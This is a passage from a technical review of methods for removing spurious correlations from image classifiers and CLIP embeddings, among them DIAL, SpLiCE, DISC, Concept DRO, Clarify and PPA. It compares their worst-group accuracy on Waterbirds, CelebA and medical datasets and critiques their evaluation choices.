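Such a count cannot show whether a misleading feature comes from the background or the bird. Brown plumage might push a duck toward "landbird" just as trees do, and DIAL+ would then remove the plumage feature too. The method relies on the spurious attribute being the main reason that images look misplaced.

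### Results for DIAL and DIAL+

The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy. BiomedCLIP is a version of CLIP trained on medical images.

| Data | Model | Zero-shot | DIAL | DIAL+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | ViT-B/32 | 78.89% / 84.27% | 83.47% / 85.54% | 83.42% / 85.28% |
| CelebA | ViT-L/14 | 73.35% / 81.20% | 85.24% / 86.87% | 85.15% / 86.54% |
| Waterbirds | ViT-B/32 | 41.37% / 68.48% | 52.82% / 71.88% | 42.26% / 68.48% |
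| Waterbirds | ViT-L/14 | 31.93% / 83.72% | 68.69% / 82.60% | 69.18% / 82.25% |
| Skin lesions | BiomedCLIP | 42.21% / 70.21% | 68.42% / 70.71% | 65.45% / 68.93% |
| Chest X-rays | BiomedCLIP | 44.83% / 61.81% | 48.28% / 61.11% | 48.28% / 61.11% |

With ViT-L/14, DIAL more than doubled worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and lost about one point of average accuracy, although TIE, using an attribute label for every image, reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.82%. On skin lesions, where the spurious cue is a coloured patch, DIAL did slightly better than TIE. The gain on chest X-rays is probably one image, since the two scores match 13 and 14 correct out of 29.

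DIAL's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 85.24%, 0.64 points higher than TIE's. The standard test set has 180 images of blond men, and no whole number of correct predictions out of 180 gives either score, so blond men cannot be the worst group for either method if both used that test set. The next smallest group is the 2,480 blond women, for whom the sampling error is about 0.7 points, so the two methods perform about equally well here.

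The results for ViT-B/32 on Waterbirds are much weaker. DIAL's 52.82% is below the 60.28% that Trager and colleagues' ideal words scored in the same comparison, and DIAL+ barely changed the classifier. *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that land and water are too varied for a short description to capture, but this applies equally to ViT-L/14. The smaller model's SAE doesn't seem to be worse either. Its features scored an average of 0.56 for how similar their activating images are, compared with 0.43 for ViT-L/14.

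Three larger models also improved on Waterbirds, by 5 to 19 points. In an image search on a set of faces, DIAL reduced the more common gender's share of the top 1,000 results from roughly 67% to 56%.

The choice of SAE can matter more than the choice of method. With ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.69% with the Matryoshka SAE, 56.01% with JumpReLU and 41.51% with BatchTopK. On the chest X-rays, JumpReLU gave 34.48% and BatchTopK 20.69%, both worse than the unrepaired classifier. CelebA scores hardly varied between SAEs. An SAE trained only on about 4,600 Waterbirds images reached 49.31% on the worst group and lowered average accuracy from 83.72% to 75.2%, probably because it had too few images to learn from.

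### Projecting out SAE features or setting them to zero

DIAL projects the selected features' directions out of the embedding, whereas Joseph and colleagues set features to zero inside the encoder. Projection removes everything along those directions, including what other features contribute, while zeroing removes only what the selected features add to the reconstruction.

Suppose DIAL selects a feature for lakes with direction (1, 0) but misses one for reeds with direction (0.8, 0.6). If an image activates them at 1 and 0.5, together they contribute (1.4, 0.3) to its embedding. Zeroing the lake feature leaves (0.4, 0.3), so some of the cue remains. Projecting out the lake direction leaves (0, 0.3). Projection also changes the embeddings of images with reeds but no lake, which zeroing would leave unchanged.

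The same property can also weaken features that identify the class. If a feature for webbed feet has the direction (0.6, 0.8), zeroing the lake feature does not affect it, but projection cuts it to 80% of its length. Projection is therefore better than zeroing when the selection misses part of the cue, but worse when the selected directions overlap with class features.

In the experiments with ViT-L/14, DIAL was much more effective with projection than with zeroing, probably because no selection finds every feature for something as varied as a background. *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also favours projection, but takes the directions from the SAE's encoder weights instead of its decoder. Its method improved fairness metrics by up to 3.2 times compared with conventional use of an SAE. This best-case result supports projection only indirectly, because the method changes both where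 the directions come from and how they are removed.

### What the parameter search optimizes

DIAL has four main settings: the share α, the strength λ, the number of neighbours and the weight of the class prompts in the class averages. To choose them without group labels, DIAL tries combinations and keeps the one with the lowest average, over the misplaced images, of

|cos(x′, t₁) − cos(x′, t₂)|

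Here x′ is the corrected embedding, and t₁ and t₂ are the text embeddings of the two attribute values, such as "male" and "female". The score is zero when every corrected embedding is equally similar to t₁ and t₂. Computing it requires no labels, so the claim to be label-free is correct in this respect.

However, the score does not reward keeping the class information, so a correction that erased both the background and the bird could score as well as one that erased only the background. The search also compares averages over different images, because two of the settings determine which images count as misplaced. A combination of settings can therefore get the best score because the images it selects were already nearly neutral.

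The limits of the search may therefore decide how much DIAL removes. The selected values of α range from 0.1 on skin lesions to 0.75 on Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, and those of λ range from 0.2 to 0.9. *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs using Sparse Autoencoders* states that the search ranges "vary based on the dataset and backbone capacity", but does not list them or explain how to choose them for a new dataset. If someone adjusted the ranges after seeing worst-group accuracy, group labels influenced the result indirectly. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published description does not rule it out. The public code repository, *DIAL*, contained only a "Coming Soon" notice in August 2026.

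DIAL+ has no attribute names to compare, so it instead chooses settings that leave few images classified differently from their neighbours. A classifier that labelled every bird a landbird would meet this objective perfectly.

The Waterbirds benchmark may also give DIAL an advantage it would not have on ordinary data. DIAL compares feature activations across a collection of images, and it seems to use the test images. The Waterbirds test set has balanced backgrounds, so bird features should have little or no activation gap. If the test set had the training set's proportions, DIAL could mistake bird features for background features, as Joseph and colleagues' selection rule could. CelebA is a fairer test in this respect because its test set keeps most of the natural imbalance.

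### SpLiCE: embeddings as sums of words

An SAE's features have no names until someone looks at them. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, avoid this by using a dictionary of actual words. They take the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from web image captions, after removing near-duplicates, and embed them with CLIP. If C is the matrix of these embeddings and x is an image embedding, SpLiCE finds the weights u that minimize

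‖Cu − x‖² + 2λ Σⱼ uⱼ, with every uⱼ ≥ 0

As in an SAE, the second term keeps most weights at zero, typically leaving 5 to 20 words per image. SpLiCE needs no training, but it must first subtract the average image embedding from the image embeddings and the average word embedding from the word embeddings. Otherwise, sums of word embeddings would fit image embeddings badly, because CLIP places images and text in separate regions of the embedding space.

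To repair a classifier, a person picks the words that describe the cue and sets their weights to zero. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on CelebA by deleting "glasses" and "eyewear". Zero-shot accuracy fell from 88% to 69% for recognizing glasses, but only from 97% to 96% for recognizing gender. They also removed background words on Waterbirds. Chen and colleagues later compared SpLiCE with SAEs on that dataset, and SpLiCE did slightly better.

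The word lists can also reveal cues that nobody suspected. In CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, "swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman", while the class "man" had no similar concepts. Bhalla and colleagues checked the pictures and found that at least 70 of the 600 women were in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

The main drawback is that SpLiCE loses information its dictionary cannot express. Its reconstructions have a fairly low cosine similarity to the original embeddings, although zero-shot accuracy usually falls by only a few points. Animal species are particularly difficult because many of their names are longer than two words. Bhalla and colleagues give the red-breasted merganser, a duck, as one example. On a bird dataset, SpLiCE could therefore describe a lake in the background well but the bird badly. Adding the class names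 to the dictionary helped considerably on ImageNet.

### Learning the dictionary by rotation

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, learn the concepts from the images instead. They prove that a fixed dictionary such as SpLiCE's must leave some reconstruction error if it cannot express the true concepts. Their own method approximates the matrix A of image embeddings as

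A ≈ ZYᵀ

where the columns of Y are 50 perpendicular concept directions and each row of Z says how strongly one image expresses each concept. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, gives the best approximation of this size. It does not settle which directions to use, because rotating Z and Y together leaves the product unchanged. Zhao and colleagues choose the rotation with Varimax, a method from classical statistics that makes each image express a few concepts strongly and the others hardly at all.

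Varimax finds the true concepts, apart from their order and sign, if the concepts vary independently and take extreme values more often than they would under a normal distribution. Independence is doubtful when a dataset has a spurious correlation, because the correlated concepts occur together. Zhao and colleagues list 4,795 images for Waterbirds, which is the size of its training set, where bird and background are far from independent.

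To find the background concepts, they compare each concept with descriptions such as "A {bird} with a {place} background", filled in with different birds and places. They set a concept to zero if its closest descriptions share a place but mention different birds. This requires knowing that the background is the problem, but not which background each image has. Because the concept directions are perpendicular, zeroing a concept is the same as projecting it out, so the choice between the two, which mattered for DIAL, makes no difference here.

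With ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 38.1% with the original embeddings, 39.0% after reconstruction from all 50 concepts, and 60.7% after removing the background concepts. Average accuracy also rose, from 84.8% to 89.6%. The CelebA experiment used eyeglasses instead of gender as the spurious attribute, and worst-group accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. Reconstruction alone accounted for 0.7 of these, so removing concepts added only 0.2 points.

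### Muting features with a few attribute labels

Two studies from 2026 apply similar ideas to ordinary image classifiers instead of CLIP. *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, by Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues, trains an SAE on the features that enter a network's last layer. It then measures each SAE feature's correlation with the presence of the cue in a small labelled set, and zeroes the 1% of features with the highest correlations. The original last layer classifies the SAE's reconstruction without retraining.

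The table gives worst-group accuracy with 25 labelled images per group, then with 200.

| Network | Data | Unrepaired | Muting | DFR | Subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 67.9% | 83.3% / 83.6% | 78.4% / 83.4% | 59.0% / 76.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Skin lesions | 33.5% | 74.9% / 74.8% | 20.6% / 73.0% | 27.7% / 58.1% |
| AlexNet | Waterbirds | 20.2% | 41.2% / 50.3% | 58.4% / 57.0% | 53.1% / 72.1% |
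| AlexNet | Skin lesions | 38.6% | 52.8% / 58.9% | 47.0% / 66.1% | 45.2% / 66.5% |

Muting's advantage is clearest on skin lesions with 25 labels per group. Choosing which features to mute takes less data than fitting a new last layer, and extra labels hardly helped muting with ResNet-50. With AlexNet, an older network, DFR and subsampling were better than muting on Waterbirds with either 25 or 200 labels per group, and on skin lesions with 200.

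The DFR scores on Waterbirds are surprisingly low, since Kirichenko and colleagues reached 92.9% with only 133 images per group. The test set also has just 100 images per group, so the sampling error is nearly four points. The Waterbirds comparison is therefore weak evidence that muting beats a well-tuned DFR, even when labels are few.

More usefully, muting works with labels from a single class. With 25 waterbirds on land and 25 on water, and no labelled landbirds, ResNet-50 still reached 81.8% accuracy on the worst group. Using one class also avoids mistaking bird features for background features. DFR cannot use such a set because it fits a classifier, which requires examples of both classes.

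Ahsan and colleagues also found that accuracy stays roughly level until they mute more than 70% of the features. They take this as a sign that the SAE separates the cue from the class cleanly. The result could equally mean that most features contribute little to the classification, so muting them would be weak evidence of what they represent.

### Finding biased concepts from gradients

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for the cue without attribute labels, using the network's mistakes on images with class labels. If a network misses a waterbird on land, the bird is already in the picture, and what the network lacks is probably water. If it mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, water is probably what misled it. The method tests which concepts would have to change to correct each mistake:

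1. For each class, cut patches from the images that the network assigns to it, and factor their activations into ten concepts. The concepts and their weights cannot be negative, so each image is a sum of concepts, as in SpLiCE.
2. For each misclassified image, move its activations a in the direction that reduces the loss L for the correct class: a′ = a − d∇L, where d is the step size.
3. Compute the concept weights before and after the step.
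4. Score each concept by averaging two rates: how often it switches on in missed images of the class, and how often it switches off in images wrongly assigned to the class. Each rate subtracts changes in the opposite direction.
5. Subtract the concepts with scores above 0.55 from the activations, restore the original length and classify the result.

If a concept for the sea is active in 70% of misclassified waterbirds and inactive in 60% of landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, its score is 0.65 and the method removes it.

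On Waterbirds, this raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 45.9% to 63.8%, while removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%. The removed concepts mostly showed bamboo and other vegetation for landbirds and waves for waterbirds. On CelebA, the method raised the worst-group accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 43.4% to 53.8%. Random removal averaged 45.4% but varied by 17.9 points between runs, so this is weaker evidence that the method found the right concepts.

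The CelebA concepts included hair length, lips and eye make-up, and none correlated strongly with the gender label. Vitry and colleagues think that gender is spread over too much of the face for concepts built from small patches to capture it. On coloured digits, the method usually identified colour correctly, but removing the colour concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, probably because those concepts also contained information about the digits' shapes.

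The search for biased concepts uses no attribute labels, but Vitry and colleagues used outlines separating each bird from its background to choose the patch size, number of concepts and threshold for Waterbirds. They reused these settings on CelebA, which is better evidence that the method can work without such outlines. The method also needs enough mistakes to analyse. On Waterbirds, these come from the validation set, where many birds appear against mismatched backgrounds.

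## Retraining on data chosen by concepts

The methods in this section use a concept to choose which images to add to training, or to guess which group each image belongs to, without editing the features. The repairs in the last few sections remove the concept from the model or its embeddings, so if the concept's estimated direction is wrong, they remove something else too.

### DISC: blending in pictures of unstable concepts

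In *Discover and Cure*, Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) assume that a spurious cue predicts the class in only some parts of the data, while a real feature, such as a bird's shape, predicts it throughout. Their method, DISC, looks for concepts whose influence varies across these parts and blends pictures of those concepts into training images from classes that lack them.

The concepts come from a bank of 224 words, such as "bamboo", "lake" and "stripes", with 200 pictures of each made by the image generator Stable Diffusion. DISC works as follows:

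1. Train a network with ERM and cluster the images of each class by its features and predictions. Combine one cluster from each class into an "environment", and reshuffle the combinations every epoch.
2. For each concept i, train a linear classifier to separate its pictures from those of other concepts. The weights give a CAV, vᵢ, in the network's last hidden layer.
3. For each environment j, compute M_j, the change that a gradient step on that environment would make to the last layer's weights. The product of vᵢ and M_j gives one number per class, which measures how strongly the environment pushes that class toward the concept.
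4. Assign the concept to the class with the highest total. The variance of that class's numbers across environments is the concept's sensitivity, Sᵢ.
5. For each class, sample its concepts in proportion to Sᵢ and blend their pictures into images from the other classes: x′ = λx + (1 − λ)x_concept. The label stays that of x, and λ is random with an average of 0.5.
6. Update the network on the blended images and repeat.

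Suppose three environments push "landbird" toward bamboo by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and toward a short beak by 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45. Both average 0.5, but the variance is 0.107 for bamboo and 0.00167 for the beak. DISC would therefore blend bamboo into pictures of waterbirds about 64 times as often as it would blend in short beaks.

DISC can mistake a real feature of a class for a spurious one, because its influence can also vary between clusters. If one cluster contains mostly gulls and another mostly cormorants, the influence of whiteness will differ between them. Wu and colleagues limit this risk by choosing which concept categories to use for each dataset. For Waterbirds they kept colours, textures and natural scenery, which leaves out most animal parts but not plumage. DISC also cannot detect a cue that is present in every image of a class, because the cue's influence never varies.

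The table gives worst-group accuracy. MetaShift contains images of cats and dogs with different household or outdoor objects, and FMoW contains satellite images from different world regions.

| Data | ERM | Group DRO | DISC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 90.6% | 88.7% |
| MetaShift | 62.1% | 66.0% | 73.5% |
| FMoW | 32.3% | 30.8% | 36.1% |

The gain is clearest on MetaShift, although the test set has only 201 cats and 259 dogs, so the sampling error is about three points. For skin lesions with seven overlapping artefacts, Wu and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve. DISC scored 55.1%, well above the 36.4% that ERM and group DRO both scored, but barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

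On Waterbirds, DISC also gives the minority group extra weight, so it needs group labels on the training images. Extra weight alone gave 76.2%. Blending in randomly chosen concepts from the same bank gave 85.9%, so choosing the concepts by sensitivity mattered less than one might expect. The choice mattered more on MetaShift, where random concepts gave 64.5% and DISC gave 72.6%.

The concepts do not have to match the cue exactly. When Wu and colleagues deleted "bamboo" and "forest" from the bank, DISC selected "canopy", "ground" and "plant" instead, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by only 0.9 points. The bank has no concept for the rulers in some skin-lesion photographs, but DISC selected "stripes", which look similar.

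### Concept Correction: labelling groups from example pictures

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Label-Efficient Group Robustness via Out-of-Distribution Concept Curation*, use pictures of the cue to label the training set. They call the general approach Concept Correction and the version that ends with group DRO Concept DRO. It has five steps:

1. Train a network with ERM.
2. Collect about 50 pictures of one value of the spurious attribute and 50 of the other. They can come from a search engine, another dataset or an image generator.
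3. Use the two sets to estimate a CAV in the network's last hidden layer, as DISC does.
4. Compute the cosine similarity between the CAV and every training and validation image. Fit two bell curves to these similarities, and label each image by the curve it fits better.
5. Combine these attribute labels with the class labels to form groups, then run group DRO. The inferred groups also replace the true ones when choosing the best version of the model on validation images.

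Concept DRO therefore uses no attribute labels from the dataset, even for tuning. With 100 generated images, it performed almost as well as group DRO with true labels on both Waterbirds and CelebA.

| Data | ERM | Concept DRO | Group DRO | Precision of inferred labels | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 88.8% | 89.9% | 76.3% | 83.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 88.0% | 88.9% | 78.0% | 78.5% |
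| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 69.3% | 74.7% | 87.0% | 96.9% |

About a fifth of the inferred labels on the two photographic datasets were wrong, but worst-group accuracy was only about one point lower than with true labels. The inferred labels also worked with Correct-n-Contrast, another training method, which teaches a network to give images of the same class similar features whatever their background. They gave 86.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 88.7% for true labels.

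The pictures do reflect expert knowledge, however. Yang and colleagues wrote their prompts knowing that the land scenes in Waterbirds are bamboo and broadleaf forests and the water scenes are oceans and lakes. Worst-group accuracy fell to 80.1% with prompts about waterbird and landbird habitats, and to 53.1%, which is below ERM, with the generic prompt "a photo of a water background" and its counterpart for land. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with generic prompts such as "a photo of a female person".

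Even with only four concept pictures, the method gave better results than grouping the images by unsupervised clustering. This supports Yang and colleagues' description of the method as robust to the quality of the concept pictures, but only as regards their number. At least on Waterbirds, the method is sensitive to what the pictures show, so someone who knows that the background is the problem, but not which backgrounds the dataset contains, could make the classifier worse.

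### Clarify: describing the error in words

In Concept DRO, someone has to suspect the cue before training. *Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) instead provides an interface where people look at a trained model's mistakes and describe them.

The interface shows validation images from one class, with correctly classified images on one side and mistakes on the other. The user completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ___ in it". CLIP then scores every image by its similarity to the phrase, and a threshold splits them into matches and non-matches. The user sees this split and a score for how well it separates the mistakes from the correct answers, and can try another phrase.

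Once the user settles on a phrase, Clarify splits the training images of that class in the same way, into D₁ and D₂, and refits the model's last layer to minimize

max(L(D₁), L(D₂))

where L is the average loss on a subset. This is group DRO with two groups, except that all the weight goes to the worse group in each batch. Sagawa and colleagues found such abrupt switching unstable in whole networks, but it should matter less for a single linear layer. The formula as printed includes only the class that the user described. Training presumably includes the other classes too, since otherwise a classifier could minimize the loss by always predicting that class.

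Lee and colleagues tested the interface on 26 people without relevant expertise, who spent an average of 2.7 minutes per dataset. All scores below are worst-group accuracies with CLIP's ResNet-50.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.4% | 31.1% |
| ERM with balanced classes | 48.6% | 65.8% |
| Clarify, average participant | 69.8% | 83.7% |
| Clarify, best participant | 82.5% | 88.8% |
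| Clarify, one of the authors | 75.7% | 89.1% |
| DFR | 78.7% | 90.6% |
| Group DRO | 81.3% | 89.2% |

On CelebA, a few words from an untrained person achieved most of what group labels did, but on Waterbirds the average participant's words improved on ERM by only 6.4 points.

Even these averages are optimistic, because they use the phrase from each participant that gave the highest worst-group accuracy, and finding that phrase requires group labels. The best phrases on Waterbirds include "forest" and "water" but also "red", "beak" and "a blurry vision". Some of them may have worked by luck, or because splitting a class almost any way changes how the last layer is trained. The interface's own score does not need group labels, but other phrases often scored higher on it.

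Several participants did notice that the CelebA model tended to miss dark blond and bleached hair, errors that the benchmark's groups do not cover. Lee and colleagues also used the interface themselves on ImageNet and described 31 cues. One was cars for the class "sliding door", because the model recognized sliding doors in buildings but not on vans. Retraining raised average accuracy on the 31 difficult subsets from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by 0.2 points. Lee and colleagues chose these subsets by looking at errors on the validation set and measured the improvement on the same set, so part of the gain may come from selecting images on which the first model happened to do badly.

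Clarify works only for cues that people can describe in a few words and that CLIP can recognize. Lee and colleagues give medical images as an example where CLIP may fail to recognize the cue.

### Project-Probe-Aggregate: removing the class to find the cue

*Project-Probe-Aggregate* (PPA; Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) infers groups without pictures or descriptions of the cue. Like JTT, it treats a biased model's mistakes as the minority images, but it biases the model by removing class information from its input instead of stopping training early.

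In the **Project** step, PPA removes the text embeddings of "waterbird" and "landbird" from the image embeddings and leaves the background. It uses the same plain projection as Chuang and colleagues, who instead remove the background from class prompts. PPA then trains a linear classifier on the projected image embeddings to predict the class.

A simple regression shows why the classifier becomes more biased. Let the class y, the bird feature c and the background s all be +1 or −1, with c always equal to y and s equal to y in 95% of images. A regression of y on both features gives c a weight of 1 and s a weight of 0, because c alone predicts y perfectly. Without c, the best weight on s is its average product with y, which is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that the weight on the cue rises whenever the cue is positively correlated with what the projection removed,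 after accounting for the features that remain.

**Probe.** PPA marks the images that the biased classifier gets wrong and divides each class into marked and unmarked images, which gives four inferred groups on Waterbirds. It then trains a new linear layer h on the original embeddings to predict the group, with the loss

−log [exp(h_g + τ ln β_g) / Σ_k exp(h_k + τ ln β_k)]

where β_g is the share of training images in group g and τ is close to 1. The added term accounts for the sizes of the groups, so h does not have to. If an image fits two groups equally well, and one group makes up 70% of the data and the other 2%, an ordinary classifier favours the larger group by ln(0.70/0.02) = 3.6. With τ = 1, this preference is in the added term, and PPA drops that term after training.

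**Aggregate.** The final weight vector for a class is the sum of the weight vectors of its two groups.

Zhu and colleagues claim that the resulting classifier minimises the average error over groups, but their proof has a gap. The best rule picks the class with the largest sum of P(g|x)/P(g) over its groups. Adding the scores h_g is equivalent to multiplying these ratios, which can give a different answer. For example, if the ratios are 8 and 0.1 for the waterbird groups and 2 and 2 for the landbird groups, waterbird has the larger sum (8.1 against 4) but landbird has the larger product (4 against 0.8).

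A better explanation is that aggregation works by cancelling the background. If each group's score is the sum of a class part and a background part, then each class's total includes every background once, and the background parts cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. Trager and colleagues' averaging of prompts works for the same reason.

On Waterbirds with CLIP's ResNet-50, the images PPA marked included 80.4% of the worst group (45 of the 56 waterbirds on land), and 44.3% of the roughly 102 marked images belonged to that group. JTT's recall was 78.6% and its precision was 24.1%. Some of the other images PPA marked may be landbirds on water, which are also minority images, so its precision may understate how well PPA identifies minority images.

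| CLIP model | Data | PPA | JTT | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 84.3% | 61.7% | 73.2% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | 91.1% | 60.2% | 80.0% | 84.1% |
| ResNet-50 | MetaShift | 90.8% | 78.5% | 83.1% | 83.2% |
| ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds | 87.2% | 83.6% | 89.7% | 90.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | CelebA | 90.4% | 75.6% | 85.6% | 88.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | MetaShift | 94.8% | 91.2% | 92.3% | 93.9% |

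Without using group labels on the training images, PPA had higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO in five of the six cases. But the ResNet-50 baselines look too weak. The same table lists ERM at 7.9% on Waterbirds. Lee and colleagues also list this figure and trace it to an earlier paper, but in their own runs with CLIP's ResNet-50, ERM reached 63.4% and group DRO 81.3%. PPA's lead over group DRO on Waterbirds is therefore probably closer to 3 points than 9. On CelebA, DFR reached 90.6% in Lee and colleagues' runs, within half a point of PPA.

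With ResNet-50, inferring the groups instead of using the true ones lowered PPA's worst-group accuracy by at most 2.5 points. A version of PPA that used the true groups reached 86.8% on Waterbirds, 91.5% on CelebA and 91.3% on MetaShift. Removing the projection had little effect on Waterbirds, where PPA still reached 81.6%, but a large one on CelebA, where accuracy fell to 70.0%.

Zhu and colleagues chose the version of the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires attribute labels for those images. They also searched for τ between 0.8 and 1.2, but this mattered less, since fixing it at 1 gave 82.7% on Waterbirds. PPA relies on CLIP's text embeddings to represent the classes, and these embeddings may fail for specialized images such as X-rays.

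### Prompt tuning with cross-projection

In *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) introduce D2CP, which combines inferred groups with projection. They first train an image generator that represents each picture by a short list of concepts. They then train a linear classifier on these concepts and pick the ones that contribute most to the classifier's confident predictions in both classes. Finally, they threshold these concepts to give each image an inferred attribute label.

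The second stage trains two sets of prompts, which here are learned vectors inserted into a frozen vision transformer and not text. One set produces features h_y for predicting the class, and the other produces features h_a for predicting the inferred attribute. Before classifying, D2CP projects each set of features away from the other branch's classifier:

h̃_y = P_a h_y and h̃_a = P_y h_a

The matrix P_a removes the directions that the attribute classifier uses, and P_y removes those that the class classifier uses. P_y is meant to keep bird information out of the attribute branch, so that P_a removes less of it from the class branch. Both branches train with group DRO, using the inferred groups and a second set of groups from an older method, XRM.

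D2CP scored 90.8% on Waterbirds and 91.8% on CelebA, against 86.5% and 88.3% for group DRO in the same table. CPT, an earlier prompt-tuning method that uses true group labels, is a fairer comparison, and it scored 93.5% and 92.0%. The table also lists PPA at 87.2% and 91.1%, but those scores are for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds and ResNet-50 on CelebA, while D2CP uses ViT-B/16. With ViT-B/16, PPA scored 84.4% on Waterbirds.

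The next table separates the parts of D2CP.

| Groups used | Cross-projection | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | No | 75.0% | 67.4% | 71.7% |
| Inferred from concepts | No | 85.6% | 84.4% | 75.9% |
| Inferred from concepts | Yes | 83.3% | 88.7% | 71.8% |
| Concepts and XRM | No | 86.9% | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Concepts and XRM | Yes | 90.8% | 91.8% | 82.2% |

With concept-derived groups alone, cross-projection raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA but lowered it on Waterbirds and MetaShift, though both drops are within the variation between runs. With true attribute labels instead of inferred ones, and without XRM, it reached 90.4% on Waterbirds, which suggests that the projection needs better labels than the concepts provide for that dataset. Zhao and colleagues, too, chose the version of the model by its worst-group accuracy on validation images, although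 they describe the method as fully unsupervised with respect to groups.

### Why inferred groups tolerate an inexact direction

The example above comparing translation with projection also shows why an inexact direction does less harm when it is used only to assign labels. In that example, the estimated background direction is (1, α), which leans toward waterbirds when α is positive. One can project this direction out or use each image's score along it to label the image's background.

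| α | Angle from the true direction | Worst-group accuracy after projection | Correct background labels, one threshold per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 14° | 76.7% | 83.4% |
| 0.5 | 27° | 67.3% | 81.4% |
| 0.75 | 37° | 57.9% | 78.8% |

Within one class, the bird part of the score is the same for every image apart from noise. The tilt therefore shifts all the scores equally, and a threshold halfway between the two backgrounds shifts with them, so only the extra noise causes any loss.

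This advantage requires a separate threshold for each class. If both classes share one threshold, as in Concept DRO, the tilt makes waterbirds on land look more like water scenes and landbirds on water look more like land scenes. The share of correct labels in these two rare groups then falls exactly as fast as the accuracy after projection, reaching 67.3% at α = 0.5. Clarify avoids this by splitting one class at a time.

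A wrong group label also does less damage than a wrong projection, because it changes only how much weight an image gets in training. The image still shows the whole bird with the correct class label. A wrong projection removes information about the bird from every image's representation, and a frozen classifier cannot recover it. Errors in PPA's projection do less damage than this, because PPA discards the biased classifier after finding its mistakes and fits the final classifier to the original embeddings.

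The Waterbirds training set, in which 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds (5%) are on land, illustrates how much labeling error the weighting can tolerate. Suppose training gives half the weight for this class to the images marked as minority and half to the rest. With perfect labels, waterbirds on land get 50% of the weight. If the marked set also includes 56 waterbirds on water, those on land get 25%, which is still five times their natural share. If the marked set includes only 28 of the waterbirds on land and nothing else, waterbirds on land get 51%, but almost all of that is on 28 photographs. A larger weight can correct the dilution from extra images, but it can't restore the variety of examples lost when images are missed.

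*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) reports an experiment of the former kind. Its detector marked about twice as many images as the minority groups contained, but retraining still raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, while accuracy on the majority groups fell by one to two points. The result comes from a single run on one dataset.

Delzer and Bender tested the same corrections with true group labels and with labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps. Switching labels changed RR-ClArC's results most, in some cases by more than 10 points, and had less effect on group DRO, DFR and P-ClArC. This partly fits the argument, since RR-ClArC uses the labels to estimate a direction. But P-ClArC does too, and RR-ClArC's results also changed noticeably on a dataset where the two sets of labels were nearly identical, so some of the difference is probably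 due to instability in RR-ClArC.

### When inferred groups go wrong

Groups unrelated to the cue are mostly useless but not harmful. In a random split of the waterbirds, both halves contain about 5% land scenes and have similar losses, so group DRO has nothing to correct. When Zhao and colleagues gave D2CP random attribute labels, it scored 75.3% on Waterbirds and 68.5% on CelebA, almost the same as ERM.

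Training with groups that follow some other feature can reduce accuracy. With generic prompts, Concept DRO scored 53.1%, almost ten points below ERM. One possible reason is that the generated pictures of "a water background" and "a land background" differed more in colour or texture than in the kinds of scene that Waterbirds contains, so the group labels followed the wrong feature. Group DRO may then give more weight to groups that contain few of the true minority images. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) deliberately varied the groups and also found that the choice mattered. With both group DRO and resampling, some divisions of the data improved worst-group accuracy, while others lowered it below the baseline.

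Methods that infer groups from mistakes, such as PPA and JTT, have a different weakness. They can infer the wrong group when a model misclassifies an image because the bird is tiny, the photograph is blurred or the class label is wrong. Zhu and colleagues found that PPA kept a high worst-group accuracy when they randomized up to 10% of the group labels within each class. But random errors do less harm than systematic ones, and their test left the class labels correct.

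Validation can also miss errors in inferred groups. Concept DRO uses the same CAV to label the training and validation images. If the CAV captures the wrong feature, the validation score measures accuracy on the wrong groups and may be high even when accuracy on the true worst group is low. A small validation set with true attribute labels would reveal this, but that set could also be used to run DFR.

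Delzer and Bender left several datasets out of their comparison because SpRAy's group labels for those datasets were not good enough. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, a method in the same study, avoids this problem because it uses no group labels.

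## A controlled comparison with very few minority images

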